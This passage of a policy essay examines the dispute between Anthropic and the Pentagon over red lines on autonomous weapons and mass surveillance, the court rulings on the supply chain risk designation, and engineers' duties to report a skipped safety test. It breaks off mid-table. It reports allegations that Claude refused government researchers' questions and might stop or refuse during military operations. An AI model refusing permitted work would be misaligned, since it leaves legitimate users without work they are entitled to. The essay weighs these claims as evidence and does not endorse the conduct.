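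This standard is demanding, but it allows a weapon that sometimes kills civilians by mistake, provided that human soldiers would have done worse. Somebody has to estimate the risks from both the weapon and the soldiers before the weapon enters service, and a few successful missions are not enough for that. Simpson and Müller compare the problem to judging a malaria drug that makes some patients hallucinate. Regulators need the rate across many patients, because one patient's hallucination does not show whether the drug is acceptable. A military can collect much of the data it needs on a weapon without firing, by comparing the targets the system proposes with those its officers choose. This partly answers the objection, which supporters of rapid deployment could raise, that only use in the field supplies such data.

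Even if an autonomous weapon has a low average error rate, a commander can't use that rate to predict what will happen in a particular attack. The International Committee of the Red Cross explains in ICRC (2026) that the weapon strikes based on a general target profile and signals from its surroundings, so its user cannot know in advance exactly whom or what it will hit, or when. This is one reason the organisation wants binding international rules. A commander can reduce the uncertainty by restricting the weapon to a small area and a short time, so the uncertainty depends partly on how the military uses the weapon.

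### Approval at machine speed

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, accepted that requiring a person to approve every attack would work as a safeguard in the short to medium term, but he doubted that it would last. He argued that weapons keep getting faster, so in some kinds of combat, especially in the air, a person will not have enough time to decide. The radio link to a human supervisor is also a weak point that an enemy will attack. A weapon that has to wait for approval will therefore lose to one that does not, and once one country removes the human, the others will have a strong incentive to follow. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes much the same conditions, in which a system may act without communications and faster than its commander can intervene.

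Human approval can also become a formality. Sparrow gives the example of a pilot who sees other aircraft as icons that a computer has marked as friend or foe. The pilot decides whether to fire, but relies on the computer to identify the targets. Kane and Chaudhry reported roughly 1,000 targets for the first day of the Iran campaign, an average of one every 86 seconds. This figure does not show how long anyone spent on each target, and several officers working in parallel would have had longer. Experiments are needed to determine how well people catch a machine's errors at such a pace, but a rule that requires approval without guaranteeing time or independent information clearly leaves a large gap.

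Anthropic's red line covers only weapons that fire without human involvement, so it did not rule out using Claude to help generate those targets.

### One model, one error

Copies of one model tend to make the same mistake in the same kind of scene, whereas soldiers make many different mistakes. Suppose a hypothetical force has 1,000 units, each with a 1% chance of misreading a certain scene. If the errors are independent, about ten units will fail, and very rarely more than twenty. If every unit runs the same model and the errors are perfectly correlated, there is a 99% chance that none will fail and a 1% chance that all will. Both cases average ten failures, so a test that measures only the average will miss the difference.

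Simpson and Müller point out that regulators license some technologies, such as drugs, by type, but inspect each large bridge separately. One approval would cover every copy of an AI model, so a mistake by the approving official would affect every copy too. An enemy who learned to deceive one copy could probably deceive them all.

Supporters of speed can answer that a single update also repairs every copy, which is much faster than retraining an army, but someone must first find the fault. The Pentagon can also spread its risk among suppliers. *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, Harris and Cho's analysis of the options for Congress, reports that by 1 May 2026 it had agreed to use AI from eight companies in classified systems. This helps only if the companies' models fail in different ways and the military uses more than one of them for the same job. The argument therefore supports variety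 and gradual introduction more than a ban.

### Who answers for a machine's killing

Sparrow's main argument is about blame. He imagines an aircraft, directed by an AI, that bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender. The aircraft has not malfunctioned. The AI knows that they are surrendering and has reasons for killing them, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow asks whom to charge instead, and rejects each candidate:

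1. The programmers may have warned the buyer of the risk, in which case the buyer accepted it. If the system learns from experience, they can also neither predict nor control what it will do. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown children do.
2. The commanding officer answers for artillery shells that go astray, but shells do not choose their targets. The more freely a machine chooses, the less control the officer has over the act for which a court would be punishing him.
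3. The machine would have to be capable of suffering for punishment to mean anything. If it could suffer in a way that mattered morally, it would have moral claims of its own, and sending it to war in place of a soldier would spare nobody.

Sparrow combines this with the premise that a war is just only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it. He argues that we owe our enemies this respect, and that we owe their families an explanation of who killed them and why. War crimes trials would also be impossible if no one were responsible. He concludes that using such weapons is unethical because it is unfair either to their victims or to the officer who takes the blame. He compares the weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough to escape their commanders' control but not mature enough to be held responsible.

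Sparrow was writing about machines more independent than any that existed in 2007, and he thought the weapons of that time raised the same problems as artillery and no new ones. Today's AI agents are closer to the machines he described, though they probably do not have ends of their own in the sense he meant.

Simpson and Müller attack the comparison with child soldiers. Joseph Kony, who led the Lord's Resistance Army in central Africa, armed abducted children, and nobody doubts that he is responsible for the killings they carried out. Giving a weapon to someone who isn't competent to use it is at least negligent, and negligent people are responsible for the results. By the same reasoning, the commanders and politicians who field a nearly autonomous weapon are responsible for what it does. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion on the ground that the commander chose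 whether to activate the weapon.

Sparrow's other premise is also open to dispute. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) observes that we do not assume someone is responsible for every event. Simpson and Müller say that nobody need be to blame if a well-built bridge collapses in the kind of heavy rain that comes only once in 300 years. They accept that the same could be true of some mistaken killings by a weapon that was built and deployed to the proper standard.

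These replies show that someone could be responsible, but they leave open what that person is guilty of. An officer who deploys a weapon that has passed its tests has taken a risk, which is very different from ordering the murder of prisoners. The same difficulty arises in law. Traditionally, a commander is liable for a subordinate's crime only if he knew or should have known of the plan and did not prevent it, or did not punish the crime afterwards. In a 2013 report to the UN Human Rights Council, Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, questioned whether commanders would understand a weapon's programming well enough for this rule to apply. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) adds that a system working at machine speed may give no warning before the harm occurs.

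Heyns suggested remedies such as assigning responsibility before a weapon is used, recording its operations and reviewing the recordings after every lethal use. If states adopted these, Sparrow's argument would set a condition for deployment rather than rule it out. But Simpson and Müller's reply is a problem for supporters of fast deployment, because if leaders are responsible for what they field, leaders who waive a test are responsible for the faults it would have found.

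### Surveillance at home

On surveillance, supporters of safeguards argue that a government can use a tool it acquired for foreign enemies against its own public. Amodei said in his interview that bulk analysis of purchased data "was just never useful before the era of AI". If he is right, the cost of hiring enough analysts used to protect people from this kind of analysis even where the law did not prohibit it.

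Heyns observed that the use of armed drones had easily spread beyond recognised battlefields. He warned that states could use autonomous weapons to suppress demonstrations and domestic enemies, and cited the remark that robots do not question their commanders or stage coups. This gives the two red lines a common basis, since a government normally needs many people's cooperation both to watch the public and to use force against it. In a statement from the Office of Representative Foushee (2026), a member of Congress objected to both uses because they threaten civil liberties and human rights. On that view, the limit on weapons could also be permanent, at least for weapons without meaningful human control.

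Such tools are also hard to withdraw. In arguing for early regulation of weapons, Simpson and Müller note that people find it easier to forgo a future gain than to give up one they already count on. Amodei's account of the military's reliance on Claude fits this. He said officers had told him that losing it would set them back six months, twelve months or more, although it had been on classified networks for less than two years. He had an interest in saying so, but an agency that had organised its work around files on residents could say the same. Those residents would find it hard to object, because most would not know what was in their files.

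A supporter of "any lawful use" can answer that Congress should change the law if it is too permissive. Amodei agrees that this is the right solution in the long run, but he worries about what happens to people's rights in the meantime.

### Deciding to kill

Suppose autonomous weapons passed every test and killed fewer people than soldiers would. In his report to the UN Human Rights Council, Heyns asked whether using them might still be inherently wrong, and said that if it is, no level of technical competence can justify it. He set out the view that a human being should make any decision to use lethal force and bear the moral burden of each death. People making that decision sometimes show mercy that the rules do not require, but a machine built to meet the legal minimum would not. UN News' *UN human rights expert urges global pause in creation of robots* reports that he thought the decision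 to allow such machines also deserved deliberation.

ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018) relates this argument to human dignity. How a person comes to be killed matters as well as whether they are killed, for enemy soldiers as much as for civilians. This objection does not depend on how good the technology is, so it would support never deploying some weapons, especially those that target people directly.

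Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, takes up the argument that autonomous weapons fail to show respect for enemy combatants. *Robots and Respect* (2016), a reply with almost the same title, denies that they differ in this from weapons that armies already accept. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* goes further and argues that there is nothing wrong with autonomous weapons in principle. The comparison with existing weapons has force, because an artillery crew firing at a map reference does not deliberate about each person there. But someone has usually deliberated about that attack, whereas a weapon that searches an area for hours may carry out attacks that nobody considered individually.

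If a machine really would spare more civilians, insisting on a human decision means that some people die so that others can deliberate, and those people could reasonably prefer the machine. A large and proven saving of lives would probably outweigh the value of deliberation. Without such proof, deliberation remains a good reason to keep a person in charge of attacks on people. Heyns was concerned with cases where a moment of deliberation is feasible, so his argument has little bearing on a gun that must stop a missile within seconds. It does count against an approval process in which an officer merely clicks through a list.

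### Rivals and delay

The objection that rivals will not wait is strongest against limits on weapons. Sparrow himself expected competition to push states towards removing human approval, and a state whose soldiers face faster machines cannot ignore the danger. Simpson and Müller answer that many states gave up useful anti-personnel landmines under the 1997 Ottawa Treaty. That shows restraint is possible, but the United States, China and Russia never joined the treaty. A rival's progress leaves less time for testing and makes a somewhat larger risk worth accepting, but it does not make an unreliable weapon reliable, and fielding a weapon sooner gains little if it is likely to hit the wrong people.

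Rivalry between countries has much less bearing on domestic surveillance. Amodei said that monitoring Americans in bulk does not help the country catch up with its adversaries. This is slightly too simple, since hostile agents also operate inside the United States, but he accepts lawful counterintelligence. Neither rivalry nor further testing removes the objection that a government should not keep a file on everyone. A supporter of rapid deployment would have to dispute that people have a right not to be monitored in this way, or show that bulk monitoring prevents harm serious enough to override that right.

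Hegseth has also complained of models that "won't allow you to fight wars". Albergotti (2026), in *Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth jabs Anthropic over safety policies*, reported from an unnamed source that he meant Anthropic's. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a federal appeals court later upheld one of the Pentagon's exclusions of Anthropic, on 25 September. The court found it reasonable for the department to worry that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. The government's evidence was that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a potential operation would violate its terms of use. That second point is hard to reconcile with Amodei's claim that the company had never objected to particular operations.

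The court was deciding whether the concern was reasonable, and it gave the government the benefit of the doubt on national security. It did not find that a refusal had killed anyone. By Anthropic's own account, the two exceptions had not affected any government mission by late February. If so, they had neither led to any deaths nor prevented any harm by then.

Some safeguards also carry a greater danger of delay than others. Planners who know about a red line in advance can choose another system, though it may be worse. They do not have that chance when a model unexpectedly declines a request during an operation.

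## Who may set the limits: the government or the supplier

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, argues that a supplier should not set any red lines for the military. Michael negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon and wrote the risk assessment behind the company's designation as a supply chain risk.

### The government's position

Michael traces his view to a review of contracts that the Pentagon had signed under the Biden administration. He described the review at a Washington conference days after the break with Anthropic, according to the technology news site iTnews. He said he had found dozens of restrictions in agreements covering the commands responsible for air operations over Iran, China and South America. Under one of them, he said, "you couldn't plan an operation" that might lead to "kinetics", meaning explosions. He added that if an operator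 broke the terms, the model could in theory "just stop in the middle of an operation". He did not name the supplier, but Claude was the only model on the Pentagon's classified systems at the time of the review.

Michael concluded that no company should "dictate a new set of policies above and beyond what Congress has passed". Voters can remove a president or a member of Congress, but not Amodei. If a supplier set a limit that Anthropic's supporters disliked, such as a ban on using its model to defend a particular ally, most of them would probably want elected officials to decide.

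However, where Congress has made no rule, an "any lawful use" clause leaves the decision to the Pentagon, which can rewrite its own directive on autonomous weapons. A supplier that refuses a use doesn't make a rule for the military, which remains free to do the same thing with another company's model. Michael's complaint was stronger while Claude was the only model on classified systems, because the supplier's terms then worked much like a rule. It became much weaker once the Pentagon had other suppliers there.

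According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic gave undisputed evidence that it cannot access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it, or see what the Pentagon's users ask. Each new version is a separate model, which the Pentagon tests before use. This evidence casts doubt on the fear that a model might stop during an operation. Michael repeated that fear in his risk assessment of 2 March, writing that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of a war.

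The government's lawyers stopped defending the claim and argued instead that a future version might contain hidden changes. Eric Hamilton, a government lawyer, had said at a hearing that if Anthropic disliked what the military was doing, it might go beyond complaining and "manipulate the software" (Washington Examiner, *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*).

Michael also wrote that Anthropic had demanded an approval role in operational decisions. He later explained that he was referring to a meeting on 4 December 2025, at which Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to a red line. Rita Lin, the judge in California, treated this as an offer to relax the limits. She was right, but Michael had reason to dislike the offer. Planners can prepare for a fixed limit, but having to call for an exception would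 let Anthropic's executives decide about a particular operation, which Amodei says a private company should not do.

Michael's description of the restrictions also does not match other accounts. In a television interview on 20 November, he said that Anthropic's terms forbid "battlefield management applications" and "weapons development", according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). But RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company permitted weapons development, foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. Lin found that Anthropic had agreed during the talks to drop most of its restrictions and had kept only the two red lines. Michael may have been thinking of older contracts or the public usage policy. Either way, by late February the two sides were arguing about two uses, so the dozens of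 other restrictions do little to justify what the government did next.

### The supplier's position

Anthropic claims the same freedom most sellers have to decline to sell for a given purpose. This claim does not depend on the company being right about surveillance or weapons. Amodei's repeated offers to help the Pentagon move to another supplier make it more credible. Laws such as the Defense Production Act limit this freedom.

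Anthropic also claims to know its product's faults. Amodei wrote in an email on 15 January 2026 that the proposed limits came from "our understanding of how these particular models behave" and were not meant to second-guess the Pentagon's expertise in running operations. Anthropic thought that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, so its objection to surveillance was about reliability as well as principle.

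The supplier's knowledge of its model is a good reason for the Pentagon to take its warnings seriously. It is a weaker reason to let the supplier make the final decision, because the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test each model without Anthropic's supervision. A drug company usually knows its product better than anyone else, but a regulator decides whether the drug may go on sale. However, the regulator's approval doesn't oblige the company to sell a drug it believes is unsafe.

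Finally, Anthropic claims that it need not wait for the law to catch up with the technology. Many companies think the law is out of date, often where it costs them money, and their opinion does not change what the law permits. But a company needs less authority to refuse to take part than to make rules for others. An accountant can turn down lawful work she thinks is wrong without claiming any power over the client. Anthropic's position is likewise sound as a decision about its own conduct. It would be much harder to defend if the company tried to control what the military does with other suppliers' models.

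### Leaving the decision to Congress and the courts

Others think Congress should set the limits, rather than the Pentagon or a supplier. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urges Congress to write limits into the National Defense Authorization Act for 2027, the annual law that sets defence policy. A supporter can argue that neither the Pentagon nor a supplier is an impartial judge, because the Pentagon has an interest in keeping its options open and a supplier has an interest in its contracts and reputation.

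Michael and Amodei also both appeal to Congress. Michael treats the laws Congress has passed as the complete list of limits. Amodei thinks Congress should pass better laws, and he wants to keep his own limits until it does. Saying that Congress should decide therefore leaves much of the dispute unresolved, because it is largely about who decides until Congress acts.

If suppliers may refuse lawful uses in the meantime, some of those uses will have to wait, whereas they would go ahead if suppliers had to accept them all. Waiting is the safer default for mass domestic surveillance, since the government can compile files on its residents later, but residents cannot easily get rid of files that already exist. Waiting is riskier for a weapon that the country might need in a war, at least if no other supplier can provide it.

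Courts can strike down a surveillance programme or a penalty that breaks the law. But they are badly placed to write a standard for how reliable weapons must be, and they tend to defer to the government on national security.

### Choosing another supplier and punishing one that refuses

A customer has as much right to refuse to buy as a company has to refuse to sell. Anthropic accepted this, and Lin described the Pentagon as "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice". At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth told Anthropic that its concerns were "understandable" but that he had many other vendors who had never raised them. There would have been little to litigate if he had simply hired one of them.

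The government went further. Its measures in February and March 2026 ranged from an ordinary customer's choice to a penalty:

- The Pentagon cancelled its own contracts with Anthropic.
- It barred contractors from using Anthropic's products in their work for the Pentagon.
- Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, including agencies that have nothing to do with defence.
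- Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even if that business was unrelated to the military.

Cancelling the contracts was plainly a matter of choosing a supplier. The bar on contractors is harder to classify. Michael defended it in his November interview by saying that the Pentagon's supply chain consists largely of weapons developers. If a contractor builds a weapon around a model that the supplier will not allow in some weapons, the supplier's limit also applies to the finished product. The Pentagon can reasonably refuse to buy such a product, although it could also have told contractors which uses it needed and let them choose a model.

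That argument does not extend to the other two measures. The federal housing finance regulator ended its use of Anthropic's products, and the Department of Veterans Affairs suspended access, though neither was likely to use Claude for autonomous weapons. The announced boycott would have taken commercial customers from Anthropic because of a disagreement with one government customer. Both measures are punishments, whatever the official reason, because they would still hurt the company after the Pentagon had found a replacement.

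The threat to invoke the Defense Production Act was different because invoking it would have taken away Anthropic's freedom to decline. Lin saw the threat as a sign that officials did not really believe Anthropic was a saboteur. The threat is much more consistent with a fear that a supplier will withdraw its product than with a fear that the supplier will secretly damage it.

Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it 50 to 100 per cent of its revenue from defence contractors and other clients connected with the Pentagon, and several billion dollars in 2026. More than a hundred business customers contacted it, worried about the designation. The company still went public in November at a value of almost $2 trillion, but a court order had suspended the broadest of the measures from late March, so its success does not show that they were harmless. A smaller supplier might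 not have survived long enough to get such an order.

### The ruling in California

The government had designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company filed two lawsuits. The California case concerned 10 U.S.C. § 3252, which lets the defence secretary exclude a source from sensitive national security systems. Congress created this power in 2010 because it worried about attacks through a global supply chain. The law defines supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage such a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it.

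On 26 March, Lin issued a preliminary injunction suspending Trump's ban, Hegseth's announcement and the designation under § 3252 while the case continued. The order neither required the Pentagon to use Claude nor stopped it from moving to another supplier.

The judge ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. On free speech, she found that Anthropic had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for that response. The government then had to prove that it would have done the same thing without the speech, and in her view it failed.

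The most telling evidence came from the government's own documents, which suggest that Michael did not believe Anthropic might sabotage American forces. He had written that the company's risk level rose partly because it was negotiating in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". On 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally designated the company, Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

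The government replied that Amodei had campaigned for AI safety for years, but that it had acted only after Anthropic refused a contract term. Lin answered that the Pentagon had also worked under Anthropic's restrictions for two years, and in that time had cleared the company for top secret work after 18 months of vetting. The refusal and the publicity came within weeks of each other, so the timing does not show which one led the government to act. Michael's risk assessment is better evidence, because he listed the contract dispute and the press coverage separately and counted both against the company. The assessment supports Lin's finding that the speech mattered, but it is less conclusive about whether the Pentagon would have excluded Anthropic over the contract alone.

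Lin also held that Anthropic did not fit the law's definition of a supply chain risk, and that the government should have given it notice and a chance to respond beforehand. The law allows an exclusion only if less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, but the Pentagon had not recorded which ones it considered. She ruled against Anthropic on a separate constitutional claim about the president's powers.

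### The ruling in Washington

The other case, which concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), went directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. In April the court declined to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference in how the Pentagon obtains vital technology during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

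On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. FASCSA covers the risk that a person may sabotage a technology, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" it. Anthropic argued that "manipulate" must refer to something hostile, like the words around it. Katsas read the word more broadly. He counted training Claude to refuse some requests as manipulation even though, as RedState quotes him, Anthropic does it "with noble intentions".

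Katsas also addressed the evidence that Anthropic cannot change a model the Pentagon is already using. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes him calling the company "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training". Anthropic can still decide what the next model will refuse to do, so the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a defence system relying on Claude would fail to act when needed. This is a better argument than Michael's original one, although the Pentagon's tests before installation should catch many such refusals.

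There was little evidence to support the worry. Part of it was that Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at an agency, apparently the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. According to Lin, the agency had been using the public version of Claude, not the one built for national security customers, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem.

The other was Anthropic's alleged objection to a military operation. RedState reports that press articles Anthropic put into the court record identified the operation as the January capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. In the California record, the alleged objection was a remark that an unnamed Anthropic executive made to a software vendor. Nobody recorded whether the executive was worried about law, morality or performance, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic had no objection.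 If he was right, the incident is weak evidence that Anthropic would obstruct an operation. It does show that a supplier's casual remark can alarm a customer that depends on it.

On free speech, the majority agreed that Anthropic had engaged in protected speech and had suffered harm, but found no causal link between the two. In its view, the Pentagon excluded the company for refusing a contract term.

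Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She wrote that Congress had passed FASCSA to protect government systems from threats such as foreign sabotage, and did not have in mind an American company that openly builds safety limits into its product. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor must agree to the secretary's demands or risk being labelled a national security threat.

Her warning is persuasive because the majority's definition covers so many companies. AI developers generally train their models to refuse some requests, which the definition counts as manipulating the product. In *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether the same reasoning would make a logistics company a supply chain risk if it refused to send staff into a war zone without enough protection, or a cloud company if it threatened to cut off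 a government customer that had not paid. The majority could answer that the secretary must still find a real danger to national security and that a court will check whether his finding was reasonable. But the court also resolved ambiguities in the government's favour, so that check is loose.

### Why the two courts could differ

Much of the difference comes from the wording of the two laws. The D.C. Circuit did not dispute Lin's view that § 3252 requires a bad motive, or that Anthropic had none.

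| | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | FASCSA |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Catch-all term | "Otherwise subvert" | "Otherwise manipulate" |
| Does the law require a bad motive? | Yes | No |
| Why the Pentagon acted | Substantially because of public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Was the process fair? | No, Anthropic had no chance to respond beforehand | Yes, prompt notice and a later chance to respond were enough |
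| Result | Mostly for Anthropic | For the Pentagon |

The cases also differed in scope. Lin considered the president's ban and the announced boycott together with the formal designation, and the first two contained the most openly hostile language. A judge who looks mainly at one department excluding one product from its supply chain can more easily see the case as a contract dispute.

Wording and scope only partly explain why the two courts' rulings differ. Both courts had to say why the government acted against Anthropic in the same week, and they gave incompatible answers. They also disagreed about urgency. The D.C. Circuit excused the lack of a prior hearing partly because war with Iran began within days, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. Lin found no emergency that would have prevented the government from hearing Anthropic first, and pointed out that a hearing would have cleared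 up the mistake about access to installed models.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic accused the majority of giving the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility. A week later, 17 former national security officials from Republican and Democratic administrations supported the request. In their brief, quoted in MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, they argued that Hegseth had announced the result and supplied the reasons afterwards. Hegseth issued his formal determination four days after his post.

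The government opposed the petition for rehearing on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not announced a decision by late November. Such petitions rarely succeed, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects this one to, because the full court has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

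Until then the exclusion stands, though its reach is unclear. Steptoe noted in October that the Pentagon had still not posted the formal exclusion order it needs to apply the ban broadly. The firm also thought the Pentagon might be exceeding its authority by telling contractors to keep Claude off some systems even for work outside Pentagon contracts.

### What the courts did not decide

Neither court decided whether Anthropic's red lines are right, so neither ruled on whether Claude is reliable enough to guide a weapon or whether the government ought to analyse Americans' data in bulk. Lin's reasoning on free speech would protect a company with foolish limits just as well, because the right to criticise the government does not depend on being correct. Katsas did not need to assess the limits either, because he reads the law as covering what a supplier does to its product, regardless of why.

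A final victory for Anthropic would therefore establish that the government had punished it unlawfully, but not that it was right to refuse. A final victory for the Pentagon would likewise leave open whether it should use the power it had won. The former officials think it should not, because no company can promise safe products "if any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation". A company that expects this treatment has a reason to remove its limits before anyone asks, or not to report faults that the Pentagon would want to know about. The Pentagon could reply that suppliers should report faults and let the customer decide how to respond. That is a reasonable way to handle faults, but it does not address a company's objection to the use itself.

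### Rules from the president and from Congress

If elected officials should set the limits, it matters which officials set them and how long their rules last. Trump's national security memorandum of 5 June 2026, which ordered the rewrite of the weapons directive, comes from the executive branch alone, so the next president can replace it as Trump replaced Biden's. A supplier that accepts an "any lawful use" clause is agreeing to uses that a later administration may permit under rules nobody has written yet. This strengthens the case for letting a supplier name its exceptions when it signs. It also gives people who trust the current administration with this technology a reason to want rules that are harder to replace than a memorandum.

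A statute would be harder to change. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the 2027 defence authorisation act (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*). The Arms Control Association reported that a Senate panel has also approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons. But negotiators were still working on the final text of the act in late November, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On 'Right To Repair' Reform*, and no clause is law until Congress passes the act and the president signs it. Congress could pass a clause restricting what the Pentagon may do with AI, a clause on what terms suppliers may set, or both. Each would settle a different part of the dispute.

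Democrats won majorities in both chambers of Congress on 3 November, after the dispute began, and will take control of the committees on 3 January 2027, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reports that they have promised intense oversight of the Pentagon, including its contracting decisions under Trump. The new Congress could therefore consider suppliers' limits even if the 2027 act does not address them, although Trump could veto a bill that he thought restricted the military too much.

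## When engineers should object, refuse or resign

A company's own engineers will often be the first to learn that it has skipped a safeguard. Few of them have any say in what their employer sells to the Pentagon, but they can object, report the problem to someone outside the company, refuse the work or resign.

Suppose an engineer works on a tool that suggests targets to military planners. The contract requires a test of how often the tool mistakes civilian vehicles for military ones when part of the sensor data is missing. She learns that her manager dropped the test to meet the delivery date, and that the delivery papers list all planned testing as complete. She does not know whether the tool would have passed.

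### What the professional codes require

Three professional bodies have codes of ethics that could apply to her. NSPE, the US National Society of Professional Engineers, and the IEEE, the main body for electrical engineers, both require members to "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public". In the code of the Association for Computing Machinery, ACM (2018), the public good is "the paramount consideration". The codes differ more on what an engineer must do when her employer disagrees with her:

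- NSPE's members must notify the employer or client, and any other appropriate authority, if someone overrules their judgment in a way that endangers life or property. If the employer insists on plans that break engineering standards, they must notify the authorities and withdraw from the project.
- The IEEE's members must promptly disclose anything that might endanger the public, though their code does not specify to whom. They also promise not to retaliate against people who report violations.
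- ACM's members must report signs of risk. If their leaders do nothing, it "may be necessary" to blow the whistle, but only after a careful assessment, because a misguided report can itself do harm.

The codes also require engineers to keep an employer's secrets, with exceptions. ACM allows members to disclose confidential information to appropriate authorities if it is evidence that someone has broken the law, the organisation's rules or the ACM code. NSPE's ethics board has written that public health and safety "must take precedence" over a client's confidentiality.

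The same board publishes opinions on invented cases, and the case in NSPE's *Engineers Duty to Report Government Contract Violations* closely resembles the engineer's. A company substitutes a cheaper test for the one in its Pentagon contract. An engineer finds that the cheaper test works just as well and recommends asking for a contract change, but does nothing more when the executives decide to continue without one. The board concluded that he had to tell them to seek the change, and to report the company to the government if they refused. Although nobody's safety was at stake, the board reached this view because the company appeared to be committing contract fraud.

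The engineer on the targeting tool has a stronger reason to report, since her company ran no substitute test and a fault could kill people. But the false papers also matter a great deal, because if the Pentagon had agreed to drop the test, there would be no fraud and her duty would depend on how dangerous the tool was. In an earlier opinion about a defence contractor, the NSPE board found that an engineer had a right, but no duty, to report his concerns about cost and delay.

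The codes are less clear about whether "the public" includes civilians in the country where the military uses the tool. ACM's code covers them most clearly, because it treats "all people" as stakeholders in computing. An engineer could read the other two codes as protecting only the public in her own country, but it would be strange for a duty to prevent deaths to exclude people abroad when the product is meant for use there.

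These codes have little force on their own, because most software engineers in the United States hold no engineering licence and many belong to none of the three bodies. *Ethics and the organizational person*, a paper on De George's work, argues that engineers have no greater duty to protect the public than any other employee in the same position. If that is right, the manager who dropped the test and a salesman who knows about it have the same obligation as she does.

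### Preventing harm and avoiding complicity

Philosophers disagree about where a duty to report comes from. Richard De George, who wrote on business ethics, based it on the harm that a report could prevent. Lee, in *DeGeorge's Conditions*, quotes his "rule of thumb", under which employees may go public about a product's safety if:

- the product will do serious and considerable harm;
- they have told their superiors; and
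- they have exhausted the channels inside the company, including the board of directors.

An employee is obliged to go public only if they also have documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer, and strong evidence that publicity will prevent the harm. A fuller wording from The Ethics Centre includes harm to users of the product and innocent bystanders, who in this case are soldiers and civilians.

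The engineer can prove that the company skipped a test, but not that the tool is dangerous. On a strict reading, De George's conditions do not yet permit her to go public, let alone require it. This result is awkward because the skipped test would have produced the evidence she lacks, so a company could protect itself from whistleblowers by testing less. *Exercise Resources (Hughes Obligatory)*, a teaching exercise about the defence contractor Hughes Aircraft, paraphrases the conditions more loosely, as a "substantial threat" of harm and a "reasonable chance of success". That version is more sensible for an untested weapon, and she could probably meet it.

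Davis (1996), in *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing*, argued instead that the duty to speak up comes from the need to avoid complicity in a wrong. It applies when an employee belongs to the organisation voluntarily, believes, correctly and with good reason, that it is doing something seriously wrong, and will contribute to that wrong through her own work unless she reveals what she knows. She need not show that anyone will come to harm or that speaking up will work. She can disclose what she knows to the public or to a suitable representative of the public.

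Davis thought that theories based on preventing harm did not fit what whistleblowers do. Kline (2006), in *On complicity theory*, lists Davis's three objections as the paradoxes of burden, missing harm and failure. Whistleblowers often suffer greatly for speaking out, although we do not normally think people must ruin themselves to help strangers. Many expose fraud that injures nobody. Many also speak too late or without effect, as Roger Boisjoly did when he testified about the space shuttle Challenger after its crew had died.

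Under the complicity theory, the engineer's duty is clearer. Her company is deceiving a customer about a weapon's safety, and the deception concerns a tool she helped to build. If the company will not correct the papers, she must tell the Pentagon, whether or not the tool works. The two theories also give different answers if the facts change:

| Situation | De George | Davis |
|---|---|---|
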